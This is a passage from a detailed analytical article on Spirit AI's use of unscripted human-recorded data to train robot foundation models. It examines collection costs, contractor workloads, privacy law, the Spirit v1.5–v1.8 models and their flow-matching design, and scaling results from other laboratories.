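The basic recording includes the gap between the fingers but not how hard they press. A light grip and a tight grip on a glass jar produce the same gap, but only the tight one will hold the jar while someone twists off the lid. This may be partly why robots still had difficulty unscrewing a bottle cap when Gao spoke to Reuters in September 2026, although he didn't give a cause.

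Guo thinks the main obstacle to adding touch data is the sensors, since models can already learn from touch. He pointed to FTP-1, a project with about 3,000 hours of touch recordings from several kinds of sensors and robots. At the same panel, Lian He of the data supplier Lightwheel (光轮智能) said that sensors can drift over long use, and that a hand in a sensor glove doesn't feel what a bare hand feels. Even a perfect recording of pressure on a glove would need converting before a robot with a metal gripper could use it.

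The handheld gripper also limits what people can demonstrate. It makes the person work with two fingers, so the movements of a five-fingered hand don't have to be translated for a two-fingered machine. But tasks that depend on a thumb, such as buttoning a shirt, are awkward to do this way, so they will be rare in the data or look clumsy. A head-mounted camera leaves the hands free and captures ordinary work, but the software then has to estimate the hand movements and convert them to a robot's.

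### What the 200,000 hours include

Spirit AI reported 200,000 hours of data in February 2026. Zhang and Xing describe it as "real interaction data," but they say it includes internet videos as well as data from teleoperation and wearable sensors.

Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) reported in June that the company's real-world collection alone had only just passed 100,000 hours by the first quarter. If this figure and the February total are both right, internet video probably made up about half of that total. It is also unclear whether the year-end target includes internet video. Zhang and Xing expect the company's total to exceed a million hours, while Gasgoo puts the target at a million hours of real interaction data. The company could meet the first target by downloading more internet video, but the second would take a lot of people.

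To go from 200,000 hours of data to a million in the ten months after February, Spirit AI would have to collect another 800,000 hours, or 80,000 a month. If 1,000 contractors supplied all of it, each would have to deliver 80 hours a month, about four hours per working day.

Lian said that a skilled collector works eight to ten hours a day and gets usable video from a third to a half of that time, with the rest lost to preparation, equipment failures and mistakes. That comes to about 2.7 to 5 hours, so averaging the four hours a day that the target requires would take nearly all of the contractors working full time and doing it well. Starting from Gasgoo's lower count, the company would have to collect 900,000 hours in nine months, or nearly five hours per contractor per day, which is at the top of Lian's range.

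Another Chinese project, by Daimon Robotics and the phone company China Mobile, aims to collect a million hours of data a year with 1,000 sets of equipment, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026). That is also about four hours per set per working day, though several people could share one set.

Spirit AI does not seem to have published a newer total. Spirit AI (2026) released its model Spirit v1.8 in December under the headline "Make Every Hour of Robot Training Data Count." 新浪科技 mentions at most 100,000 hours of pre-training data for v1.8. This doesn't show that the company missed the target, because it may own far more data than it used for that model. But between the February and December announcements, its emphasis shifted from how many hours of data it would have to how much a model learns from each hour.

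The million-hour target has a weak basis. Gao Jiyang, who runs the competitor Galaxea AI, estimates that a breakthrough will take 1 million to 10 million hours. He got this range by converting the amount of text used to train large language models into hours of robot data. Peng Pai, who works on models at the cleaning-robot company Coowa (酷哇科技), told the August panel that nobody can currently confirm or refute such numbers. He added that a model may learn less from 100 kilometers of driving on an empty road than from one plastic bag at the entrance to a busy food market.

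### The cost per hour

Spirit AI says its own equipment, now in its fifth generation, cut the cost of collecting data by 90 percent compared with traditional methods. Those methods are mainly teleoperation, which Gasgoo says often costs hundreds of dollars an hour. At $200 an hour, 800,000 hours would cost $160 million, or about 1.1 billion yuan. That is more than twice the roughly 500 million yuan that Han set aside for data from the June funding round. At a tenth of that rate, the same hours would cost about 110 million yuan.

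Judging by wages, the company's figure seems at least plausible. 东方财富网's *时薪45元 “数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (2026) reports that people who film household tasks earn 45 yuan (about $6.50) an hour. If an employer pays that for every hour worked but can use only a third to a half of those hours, each usable hour costs 90 to 135 yuan ($13 to $20) in wages. Equipment, checking and management add to that cost, so a 90 percent saving is most plausible if the teleoperation it replaced cost well over $200 an hour.

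An hour of data from a handheld gripper isn't equivalent to an hour from a robot, although the comparison counts them equally. If a model needs three hours of handheld data to learn what it could learn from one hour of teleoperation, the real saving is 70 percent, which is still worthwhile.

### How unscripted the data is

In July 2026, Han told 证券时报 that he wants "dirty data," meaning recordings in which a bottle slips out of someone's hand, an object blocks the view, or an interruption stops the task halfway. The reasoning is that training only on perfect demonstrations gives a model no example of what to do when a bottle rolls away.

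In September, Reuters saw dozens of young people wearing sensors repeat motions such as opening fridges, unlocking safes and cutting vegetables at a training center in the company's Beijing offices. This doesn't sound "unscripted" if the word means that a person gets only a goal and decides how to reach it.

The two can be reconciled. People can open a fridge many times and do it differently each time, especially if someone keeps moving the food. The Beijing center had dozens of workers on the day of the visit, compared with about 1,000 contractors nationwide, so it may supply only a small part of the data. But the visit shows that Spirit AI still has people repeat chosen motions. The company probably uses both scripted and unscripted recordings, and the unscripted ones could make up anywhere from a modest share to nearly all of the total.

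Gasgoo reports that Spirit AI had over 300,000 collection points in more than 100 cities, which is some indirect evidence that its recordings are varied. If each point is a separate spot, such as a kitchen counter or a workbench, then 100,000 hours of recordings average only 20 minutes per spot. Mifeng, a data company that had collected over a million hours by the end of August, listed a little over 10,000 environments, or closer to 100 hours each, according to 第一财经's *觅蜂已累计生产超过100万小时高质量无本体数据* (2026). One environment might contain many collection points, so the real gap is probably smaller.

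Spirit AI also cleans the data it collects. According to Sina Tech (新浪科技), software checks for missing sensor frames, drifting positions, movements beyond the allowed limits and abnormal paths. A vision-language model then flags irrelevant actions, pointless repetition and demonstrations that don't match the instruction. People review the results, and 95 percent of the data passes.

Messy behavior can still be measured accurately. Han wants accurate recordings of a dropped bottle, but a recording in which the tracking failed is useless. Software can't always tell the two apart, because a hand lunging after a falling bottle also makes an abnormal path. A strict filter would therefore delete some of the moments Han values.

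### The argument over simulation

Spirit AI could avoid much of this work by generating data in software, as many of its competitors do to save money. Gao objects that simulators still get electric cables wrong. A simulator can treat a box as one solid piece, but it has to treat a cable as a long chain of small pieces that pull on each other. A slight error in the cable's stiffness or friction can leave the plug at its end in the wrong place, and a model may then learn a movement that works only on the simulated cable.

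Huang Darong, a data entrepreneur interviewed in DoNews's *机器人的数据生意* (2026), compares robots to self-driving cars, whose developers collected tens of millions of hours on real roads before using synthetic data to fill in rare and dangerous events. By then they had enough real driving data to check the synthetic data against. Huang thinks robot developers haven't reached that stage, and that a simulation made now may look reasonable without helping a robot work reliably. Huang has an interest in selling real data, but the comparison is fair.

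Supporters of simulation point to situations that nobody can record. Lian gave the example of a nuclear power station, which can't shut down for a robot to practice. A simulator can also supply exact physical quantities, such as the stress inside a robot's arm, that real sensors can't cheaply measure everywhere. Peng puts simulation in the middle of the data pyramid, where Spirit AI puts handheld grippers. He uses it to produce more examples of failures, because developers can recreate a rare accident within hours and then vary it as often as they like.

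雷峰网's *全行业两年攒下百万小时数据，影溯想 1 个月生产完* describes a simulation center in Hangzhou where Yingsu (影溯) hopes to produce a million hours of data in a month. Yingsu's output depends on the number of simulated environments and the available computing power, while Spirit AI's depends on people and their working hours. At 80,000 hours a month, Spirit AI's contractors would need more than a year to produce that much.

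The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Gao accepts that simulation works for rigid objects, and Lian expects developers to keep mixing simulated, handheld and first-person data for a long time. Spirit AI's position makes sense for a company that wants its robots to fold clothes and plug in cables. It is less convincing as a rule for all robots, because much useful work involves moving rigid objects such as boxes.

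### The people who make the recordings

Most reporting on working conditions covers other Chinese data projects, so Spirit AI's terms may differ. Gasgoo's *Stay-at-Home Moms and Retirees Start "Working" for Robots* (2026) reports that Mifeng already recruits many of its collectors from retirees and stay-at-home mothers in ordinary neighborhoods, often through local partners. Mifeng's app will let the public rent a recording device, choose tasks, upload the results and get paid once the company approves them.

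JD.com runs a larger project. It plans to recruit more than 100,000 residents of the city of Suqian to wear its cameras while they do their usual chores, and it wants over 10 million hours of video within two years. In Huishui, a county in Guizhou province, the local government leads the effort and a state-owned company operates it. Residents there record themselves folding quilts and sorting vegetables at home, and hotel staff record themselves cleaning rooms.

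Payment on approval can make the hourly rate misleading. If the 45 yuan applies only to approved recordings, and Lian's estimate of a third to a half holds, an eight-hour day earns 120 to 180 yuan. Workers then lose pay when equipment breaks or an attempt fails. Someone who drops a bottle and fears the recording will be rejected will also probably start again, so the company loses the accident Han was hoping for. Spirit AI could avoid this by paying contractors for their time, or by telling them clearly that it accepts recordings that include accidents.

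Recording in homes also raises privacy problems that a training center mostly avoids. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, generally requires a company to get consent before processing information about an identifiable person. It requires separate consent for sensitive information, such as biometric data, and a parent's consent for children under 14. A contractor can consent to their own recording, but the camera may also capture a visiting neighbor, a child doing homework or a bank letter on the table.

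The law doesn't cover data that a company has anonymized so that nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Blurring faces does little harm to a robot model's training, since the model mainly needs to see hands and objects, but a voice or an address on an envelope can still identify a household. A September 2026 article in 证券时报 on the move to crowdsourced collection discusses privacy compliance and anonymization. On a production line, the employer also has to agree, and it may worry more about trade secrets than about faces.

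Practitioners complain about the quality of the data at least as much as about its quantity. In Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026), Liu Lige of JD Logistics says that parcels in laboratory recordings mostly have standard shapes, while real warehouses are full of reflective packaging, soft bags and tangled tape. This supports Spirit AI's decision to record in homes and factories. Wu Wei, who runs the robot-model company Manifold AI, says that the industry concentrates on recording data and neglects cleaning, labeling and checking it.

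Data from different sources is also hard to combine. Liu Dong, chief executive of another robotics company, XYZ Embodied AI, said the company once tried to train on more than 200,000 pieces of data from over 20 brands of robot, but couldn't use the mixture until it had converted everything to one format. Even robots of the same model can differ between production batches. Handheld devices avoid some of this because one company can make them all alike, but Spirit AI is on its fifth generation of equipment in about two years. Unless each new version records in the same way as the last, Spirit AI will have to convert its own older data.

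## The Spirit models and the company's comparison of scripted and unscripted data

Spirit AI tested its preference for unscripted data while developing Spirit v1.5, a model it released in January 2026. It pre-trained one model on scripted demonstrations and another on unscripted ones, then compared how they learned new tasks. The model trained on unscripted data did better, and the company published the result in a post titled "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models." Later versions, v1.6 in June and v1.8 in December, changed the design and the data further.

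### How Spirit v1.5 is built

According to the model card, Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5 (Base)* (2026), Spirit v1.5 combines two networks. One is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open vision-language model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters. The other, the action head, is a diffusion transformer. Chatbots also use transformers, but this one turns random numbers into movements instead of producing words.

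Action heads are usually much smaller than the vision-language models they work with. *A1* (2026), another open robot model, uses an action head with about 400 million parameters. If Spirit AI's is near that size, v1.5 is well under Han's limit of ten billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the Qwen network needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which a robot's own computer might have. But the README for the code, Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5* (2026), lists only an NVIDIA A100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes, as tested hardware, so it is unclear whether v1.5 would run fast enough inside a robot.

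The company released v1.5 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. The January release also included a version fine-tuned for one task, moving objects into a box. Spirit AI promised to release the code for further fine-tuning by the end of March.

According to China Daily (2026), Han believes a single network makes fewer errors than a chain of separate programs, where the perception program passes its mistakes directly to the planner. Qiu Jiefan, an associate professor at Zhejiang University of Technology, told the newspaper v1.5 had shown strong overall capabilities, but the technology was not yet ready for large-scale deployment.

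### From random numbers to a movement

When v1.5 has to put a cup in a box, for example, the Qwen network first encodes the pictures and the instruction. The computer then fills a table with random numbers. Each row stands for one moment in the near future, and each column for something the robot can control, such as a joint or the gripper. The table has 60 rows by default.

At this stage the numbers in the table are random and don't describe a useful movement. The diffusion transformer uses them and the description of the scene to estimate how each number should change. The computer changes the numbers by part of the estimated amount, and the transformer makes a new estimate from the result. After a few passes, the rows describe a smooth reach toward the cup. The robot makes this movement, and the process starts again with new pictures and new random numbers.

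Repeated passes take less computation than they might seem to. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a much larger model with a similar action head, which runs four times per chunk. The vision-language network runs only once per chunk because the images stay the same during those passes.

At 50 commands a second, 60 rows would last 1.2 seconds, a long time for a robot to go without new pictures. Users of v1.5 can set a shorter chunk, but then the large network has to run more often.

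### The training objective

Spirit AI's January release contained code for running the model, but not for training it. The company acknowledged borrowing code from openpi, which Physical Intelligence published for its π0 models. These use flow matching, so v1.5 probably does too. The standard objective, which *ScaleVLA* and *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) both use in nearly the same form, is

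L(θ) = E ‖ v(A(τ), τ, o; θ) − (A − ε) ‖², where A(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA.

A is a chunk of movements from a demonstration, and ε is a table of random numbers of the same size. The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions in which they are mixed. The mixture A(τ) is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstration at τ = 1. The observation o contains the images, the instruction and the robot's state. From all this, the network v, with parameters θ, estimates the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The correct direction is A − ε. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared errors over the whole table, and E is the average over many demonstrations, random tables and values of τ. Training adjusts θ to minimize this average, L.

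Suppose that, for one number in the table, the demonstrator's movement was +1, the random number was 0.2 and τ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.6 and the correct direction is 0.8. Half of the path remains, so adding half of 0.8, or 0.4, brings 0.6 to 1.

### Why this suits people who do things differently

The random starting point matters when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the cup, and half of the people in the recordings reached around it on the left (+1) and half on the right (−1). A simpler network trained to output one movement with the smallest squared error would predict the average, 0, and the robot would hit the bottle.

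Flow matching also minimizes a squared error, but the network receives the partly mixed table, which helps indicate the side of the reach. At τ = 0.9, nearly all the noise is gone, so the numbers are close to +0.9 for left-hand reaches and −0.9 for right-hand reaches. A network that receives +0.8 can therefore identify a left-hand reach. When the robot runs, some random starting tables lead left and others lead right, and almost none end in the middle. The next chunk is unlikely to switch sides, because by then the pictures show the gripper to the left of the bottle, and people in that position continued left.

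*Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses the same kind of action head, partly because it can handle several valid movements. This ability matters less with scripted data. If a script tells everyone to go left, the average of their movements is still a good reach. *A1* offers a simpler head that predicts the movement directly, and describes it as quick to fit a task and good at suppressing noise.

Flow matching can represent many ways of doing a task, but it can't by itself separate mistakes from successful attempts. If one demonstrator in twenty knocked the bottle over, a model that reproduced the recordings perfectly would also knock it over one time in twenty.

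### Scripted against unscripted

Spirit AI pre-trained one model on scripted data and another on the same amount of unscripted data, then fine-tuned both on new tasks. In a single unscripted session, an operator might grasp and twist objects, open containers, use both hands and recover from errors.

Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the release, reports that the model pre-trained on unscripted data converged faster, meaning that it needed less fine-tuning before its error leveled off, and had a lower validation error. The company called the time saved significant, but the announcement gives no figures for either result.

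The equal budgets are the best part of the design. Developers often compare a new model with an older one that had less data, so nobody can tell whether the new data was better or there was just more of it. Here, quantity should not explain the difference, although "budget" could mean hours, demonstrations or money. If it meant working hours, the scripted model may have received less actual manipulation, because an operator who repeats a movement 50 times also has to put the objects back 50 times.

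A bigger difficulty is that unscripted sessions usually cover more tasks and objects. Scripted operators might have produced an equally good model if they had followed 300 different scripts in 100 kitchens. Spirit AI could separate the effect of variety from the effect of scripting by training four models, one for each combination of scripted or unscripted data and few or many tasks. If the two models trained on many tasks performed equally well, the advantage of unscripted data would come from its variety rather than the lack of a script.

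The company almost concedes this in its own conclusion, where it credits "task diversity, rather than task purity." It could still be right to avoid scripts, because writing and supervising 300 of them is a lot of work, and people left to themselves produce variety without it. But that only makes unscripted data easier to collect, and a competitor with a large staff could reach the same variety with scripts.

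Both measurements also leave out the robot's success rate. Faster convergence reduces computing time during fine-tuning, but a customer would benefit more from recording fewer demonstrations, which convergence speed doesn't measure. A physical test might have favored unscripted data even more strongly, because recordings of people recovering from errors help most after the robot has made its own error, a situation that validation loss doesn't test. Alternatively, the robot might have copied the operators' hesitations and become slower. The published measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities.

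The January announcement doesn't mention wearable devices, and "operator" usually means someone steering a robot. If the operators were steering robots, the experiment compared two ways of collecting robot data. The results would then support unscripted demonstrations, but they wouldn't show whether recordings of people, with no robot present, can replace those demonstrations. Spirit AI combined unscripted collection and human recordings into one strategy in its February funding announcement, but each needs separate evidence.

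Outsiders can use the January release to check how v1.5 performs, but they can't easily repeat the comparison because the README lists neither of the two comparison models and the repository contains no training data.

Spirit AI also claimed that v1.5 keeps getting better at new tasks as the amount of varied data grows. This is plausible because most models improve with more data at first. But the company compared scripted and unscripted data at only one size, which can't show that unscripted data scales better. To show that, it would need to train on both kinds at several sizes, perhaps 500, 5,000 and 50,000 hours, and see whether performance levels off sooner with scripted data.

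### What "dirty" means

Someone recorded opening jars might open ten in ten different ways, drop one, or wear a sensor that loses track of their hand. People could reasonably call any of these recordings dirty, but they affect training differently.

When Spirit AI praised "dirty" data in January, it mainly meant varied data. It meant the same in February, when it said that competitors had hit a ceiling by "over-curating" their data. In July, Han also included accidents such as a dropped bottle, but the company still screens its recordings for sensor faults and pointless repetition.

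Sloppy work, such as a crooked, slowly folded shirt, is harder to classify because it is neither a sensor fault nor an instructive accident. Physical Intelligence found in *π0.7* (2026) that adding lower-quality laundry demonstrations harmed models trained in the usual way, but helped when each recording was labeled for quality and speed. Such labels could plausibly solve the bottle problem above, since they let a model learn from a bad demonstration without imitating it when the robot is working. Spirit AI's January comparison didn't separate the effects of variety and sloppiness, so the model trained on unscripted data may have done better despite some sloppy demonstrations.

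### What v1.6 added

Spirit AI announced v1.6 in June 2026. It combines the VLA with a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene. According to 虎嗅网, the company combined the two to help the system learn future states and actions more effectively.

When v1.5 trains on a recording of somebody opening a fridge, the algorithm checks only whether it predicted the hand's movement. With a world model, the algorithm can also check whether the network predicted where the door would end up. Developers commonly do this by adding a second error to the first:

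L = L(action) + λ L(future).

L(future) measures the error in predicting the later scene, and λ sets its weight. Including this error gives the model more to learn from in each recording. It can also be calculated for internet video, which shows the door opening but contains no robot commands.

Spirit AI doesn't seem to have published the training objective for v1.6 or explained what form the model's predictions take. Since Gao thinks predicting every frame of a video takes too much computation, the model may predict a compressed summary of the scene. Gasgoo describes the design as one deeply integrated system, unlike the common approach of joining separate modules. That fits the company's preference for a single network, but it doesn't show that an integrated design works better.

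In July, the company demonstrated v1.6 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai by telling a Moz1 robot to tidy up a living room. 证券时报 reported that the robot put a cola in the fridge and loaded dirty bowls into a dishwasher. When a child threw a ball of tissue on the floor, the robot stopped to put it in the bin, then resumed its original task.

To go back to what it had been doing, the robot needed some record of it, which most VLAs don't have. A screen showed the robot breaking the instruction into steps and choosing the next one, so this planning may have mattered as much as the world model. The demonstration also didn't show a success rate, because the audience saw one tidy living room and couldn't know how many attempts had failed in rehearsal.

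### The learning curve of v1.8

In December, Spirit AI released v1.8 with open weights and with much more detailed numbers. They include a scaling law for prediction error:

E(N) = c N^(−α).

N is the number of hours of pre-training data, c is a constant and α sets how fast the error E falls. 新浪科技 gives α as 0.0278 for v1.5 and 0.0347 for v1.8, an improvement of about 25 percent. The company says v1.8 gains as much from ten times the data as v1.5 would from about 18 times.

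Both exponents are small. Ten times as much data cuts the error by 6.2 percent for v1.5 and by 7.7 percent for v1.8. Going from 200,000 hours to the company's target of a million would cut v1.8's error by 5.4 percent, and halving it would take about 470 million times as much data. But part of the error probably can't be removed, because whether a particular person will reach left or right can't be predicted. A small fall in the total error could therefore be a large fall in the part that makes robots drop things, but only tests on robots can show whether it is.

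IT之家's *千寻智能开源具身基础模型 Spirit v1.8* (2026) leads with another result, that v1.8 had a lower error after 500 hours of pre-training than v1.5 had after 5,000. The company also estimated that v1.5 would need about 2.2 million hours to match v1.8 at 5,000. These figures imply that v1.8's error was about 14 percent lower than v1.5's at 500 hours and about 16 percent lower at 5,000. Only a little of v1.8's advantage at 5,000 hours therefore came from its error falling faster as data was added.

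It is hard to tell where that advantage came from, because 证券时报's *千寻智能全球开源新一代具身基础模型Spirit v1.8* reports that the company improved data quality, diversity and the mixture of sources together. Better quality control is a form of cleaning, so v1.8 doesn't clearly show that dirty data works better. If anything, it suggests that the company now values accuracy and variety equally.

The curve supports the January claim about continued improvement, since v1.8's error was still falling at 100,000 hours. But there is no curve for scripted data to compare it with.

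### Spirit AI's own robot tests

Spirit AI also compared v1.8 with Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on its Moz1 robot. It fine-tuned all three with the same amount of Moz1 teleoperation data and the same computing resources, then tested them on household tasks that were new to them. In a separate test, each model received 20 demonstrations per task.

| Test | Spirit v1.8 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 |
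|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations of the task, 194 instructions | 40.4% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| 20 demonstrations per task, 94 cases | 62.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

These gaps are too large to be mostly due to chance. But Spirit AI chose the tasks and ran the tests on its own robot. It had also designed its handheld recorders so that the robot could accurately replay their movements. Xiaomi and Physical Intelligence had trained their models for other robots. Equal fine-tuning reduces Spirit AI's advantage but does not remove it.

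A test on a Franka robot arm, which is common in laboratories, partly answers the objection. Franka recordings made up less than 1 percent of v1.8's pre-training data, although 1 percent of 100,000 hours would still be 1,000 hours. Over 24 tasks, v1.8 succeeded 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano. On the seven tasks outside the training distribution, v1.8 scored 52.9 percent.

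These tests measure success rates on physical robots, which the January comparison did not. But the models differ in design, training and developer as well as in data. Comparing v1.8 with a version trained on scripted recordings would have been a better test of Spirit AI's case for unscripted data than comparing it with either competitor's model.

### Ninety-five percent after one hour

When v1.6 came out, Han told the National Business Daily that his short-term target was a 95 percent success rate after one hour of fine-tuning. The Chinese wording could mean an hour of new recordings or an hour spent training on them. An hour of recordings is the more useful goal, because a company can shorten training by renting more processors, but somebody has to perform every demonstration.

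To show what v1.8 could do, Spirit AI used 100 demonstrations for each of six kinds of household task, including making a salad and plugging in a laptop charger. If each demonstration took 36 seconds, that would be an hour of data per kind of task. 新浪科技 describes what the robot did but gives no success rates, so these results don't establish whether the company has reached the target.

The test with 20 demonstrations is a better guide. v1.8 failed 38 percent of the time in that test, while Han's target allows 5 percent. Five times as many demonstrations would surely help, and a simple factory job may be easier than the household tasks tested, but the failure rate would still have to fall by a factor of more than seven.

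A 95 percent success rate may still be too low for a factory. At that rate, a robot that does a job once a minute would fail about 24 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to notice and correct each failure. 虎嗅网 adds that models that reach 95 percent under controlled conditions often do worse on production lines, where the light changes, materials deform and equipment wears out.

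## Other laboratories' experiments on training robots with human data

Spirit AI's published robot tests compare models that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much the human data contributed. Researchers elsewhere have trained the same model on different amounts or kinds of human recordings while keeping the robot data fixed. Nearly all of them found that more human data helps. They agree less on how long the gains last and which kinds of "dirty" data help.

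Gao co-wrote an early study of this kind, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, in 2024. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar surroundings improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. Once each place or object had enough demonstrations, recording more made little difference. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting data for two tasks, and the resulting models succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places with new objects.

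These results help explain why Gao objects to having people repeat a movement 50 times. But each model in the study learned a single task, such as pouring water, from recordings of people doing only that task. The study therefore supports recording data in many different rooms. It doesn't test whether people should do whatever they like in each room, or whether one model can learn thousands of tasks together.

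### A straight line up to 20,000 hours

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at NVIDIA, extended the approach from single tasks to 6,015. It used 20,854 hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, in 9,869 scenes, including shops, repair businesses and homes. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. Most of these estimates were noisy, although 829 hours came from Apple headsets that track hands more accurately.

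The researchers trained a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of this video. They then measured its validation loss on 2,000 other human recordings and fitted the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D).

L is the squared error in the predicted wrist and hand movements, D is the amount of data, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is log-linear, so every doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount. The fit has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be perfect. A formula with two adjustable constants will often closely fit five steadily falling points, but this result is still unusually regular for robotics.

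The team also fine-tuned the models on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71 percent of its attempts. For example, a robot that grips a bottle and turns the cap three times without removing it earns 0.6. Models with lower error on human recordings also did better on the robot, although lower error doesn't guarantee better robot performance.

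The models still needed robot data, though sometimes very little. In another test, the researchers added about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, all of similar tabletop tasks filmed from matching viewpoints. With just one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of a new task, the model then scored 88 percent at folding a shirt and 55 percent at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the large human dataset or without the matched recordings failed.

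### What the line implies for a million hours

Spirit AI's plan to go from 200,000 hours to a million would multiply its data by five. Under the EgoScale formula, the error would fall by

0.003 × ln(1,000,000 / 200,000) = 0.003 × ln 5 ≈ 0.0048.

Going from 4,000 hours to 20,000 also multiplies the data by five, so it gives the same drop of 0.0048. But that step takes 16,000 hours of new recordings and Spirit AI's takes 800,000, so each new hour in Spirit AI's step would contribute a fiftieth as much to the drop.

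Even this is a guess, because it extends the line to 50 times the largest amount of data in the study. Zheng and colleagues define D as hours, but with their printed constants, the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The constants make sense if D is in thousands of hours. In that case, the error was 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and would be 0.0033 at a million and zero at about three million. The line has to flatten before then, because no model can predict exactly how a stranger will reach for a cup.

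The measured range is also too narrow to rule out other curves. A power law through the same two end points stays within about 3 percent of the straight line between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, but at a million hours it gives an error of 0.0081, about two and a half times the straight line's. From 200,000 hours to a million, the straight line predicts a 60 percent fall in error, while Spirit AI's power law for v1.8 predicts about 5 percent.

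Zheng and colleagues were careful not to extrapolate. The problem with doing so is clearer in the robot scores. If task completion kept rising at its average rate between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, it would reach a perfect 1.0 at about 170,000 hours. In February, Spirit AI reported having more data than that, and its robots are far from perfect.

### Dyna-2 and the million-hour test

In August 2026, the American company Dyna Robotics (2026) announced Dyna-2, a world-action model (WAM), which predicts future images and robot actions together. The company pre-trained it only on egocentric human video. It trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, with the same mix of sources each time.

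These datasets were nested, meaning that each one contained all the smaller ones. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), JD.com's paper on its own robot model, also uses nested sets in its scaling study, with 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the company's EgoLive videos. Because each larger set only adds videos to the smaller ones, researchers can more confidently attribute a difference in scores to the added videos.

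According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna-2's overall score on 14 tasks rose with each tenfold increase in video, after fine-tuning on robot data:

| Hours of human video | Overall score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

The robot's score kept rising past 20,000 hours and past 100,000, but it stayed far below the perfect score that EgoScale's trend would suggest. The model's error on unseen human video followed a power law and fell by only about 12 percent over the whole range, while the robot's score more than doubled. This supports Spirit AI in one respect, because its own error curve is nearly as flat and Dyna-2 suggests that a flat curve can accompany large improvements on a robot.

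The last tenfold increase in hours added 8 points. If that gain was spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, going from 200,000 hours to a million added about 6 of them. That would be useful, but it isn't clear that it would justify recording another 800,000 hours.

Dyna Robotics says that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour. Four dataset sizes are too few to establish that, and one of the company's tasks looks like a counterexample. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, then succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million. If this was one of the 14 tasks and all of them counted equally, it accounts for more than 6 of the last 8 points of improvement, and the other 13 tasks improved by less than 2 points on average. A company that wanted its robot to turn keys would have seen no progress before paying for most of the data.

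Dyna Robotics designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and topicqueue notes that the company released no weights, code or data. The study is the only direct evidence at the scale Spirit AI is aiming for, so it would be good for another laboratory to repeat it, but few have the million hours of video required.

### Human hours against robot hours

Most of these studies add human data to a fixed amount of robot data. *HumanScale* instead compared the two directly by pre-training on equal hours of one or the other and then fine-tuning on the same robot demonstrations. Human video led to lower error on held-out robot recordings, especially for tasks that the fine-tuning data didn't include. The error fell log-linearly between 100 and 5,000 hours, with an R² of 0.86 for tasks in the fine-tuning data and 0.94 for the others. The team credits the variety of the human recordings, which cover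 more per hour than recordings made at a robot station.

That comparison measured prediction error, but several of the same researchers then measured task success in a simulator. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a WAM on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video and fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks. Each test consisted of 2,500 attempts, far more than would be practical on a real robot.

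| Test scenes | No human video | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 87.9% | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| New backgrounds and table textures | 29.2% | 49.1% | 73.2% |
| Also new lighting, clutter and table height | 7.7% | 21.5% | 42.9% |

Human video made almost no difference to this version of the model in familiar scenes but a very large difference in unfamiliar ones. Spirit AI's data may therefore help a robot bolted to a factory floor under constant lighting only a little, but it could help a robot that has to work in a different living room every day a lot.

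The curve may be somewhat too steep. The researchers used larger training batches for larger datasets, from 512 examples up to 8,192, so the 50,000-hour model also received more computation. They did this because models trained on small datasets got worse with further training. They also chose the best saved version of each model separately for each kind of scene, which probably raised all the scores a little.

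Pre-training on human video also reduced the need for robot demonstrations. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task outperformed one trained on 50 demonstrations per task and no human video. This may be the most valuable finding for Spirit AI, because a new customer's task always requires some robot data, and collecting it by teleoperation is expensive.

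Human data did much less for robots that received no demonstrations of the task. In a second version of the model, trained on human and robot data together, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success over 20 real-world tasks from 20.0 to 30.5 percent, so the robot still failed most of the time. This experiment comes about as close as any of these to testing the full claim that human recordings can teach a model to control robots in general.

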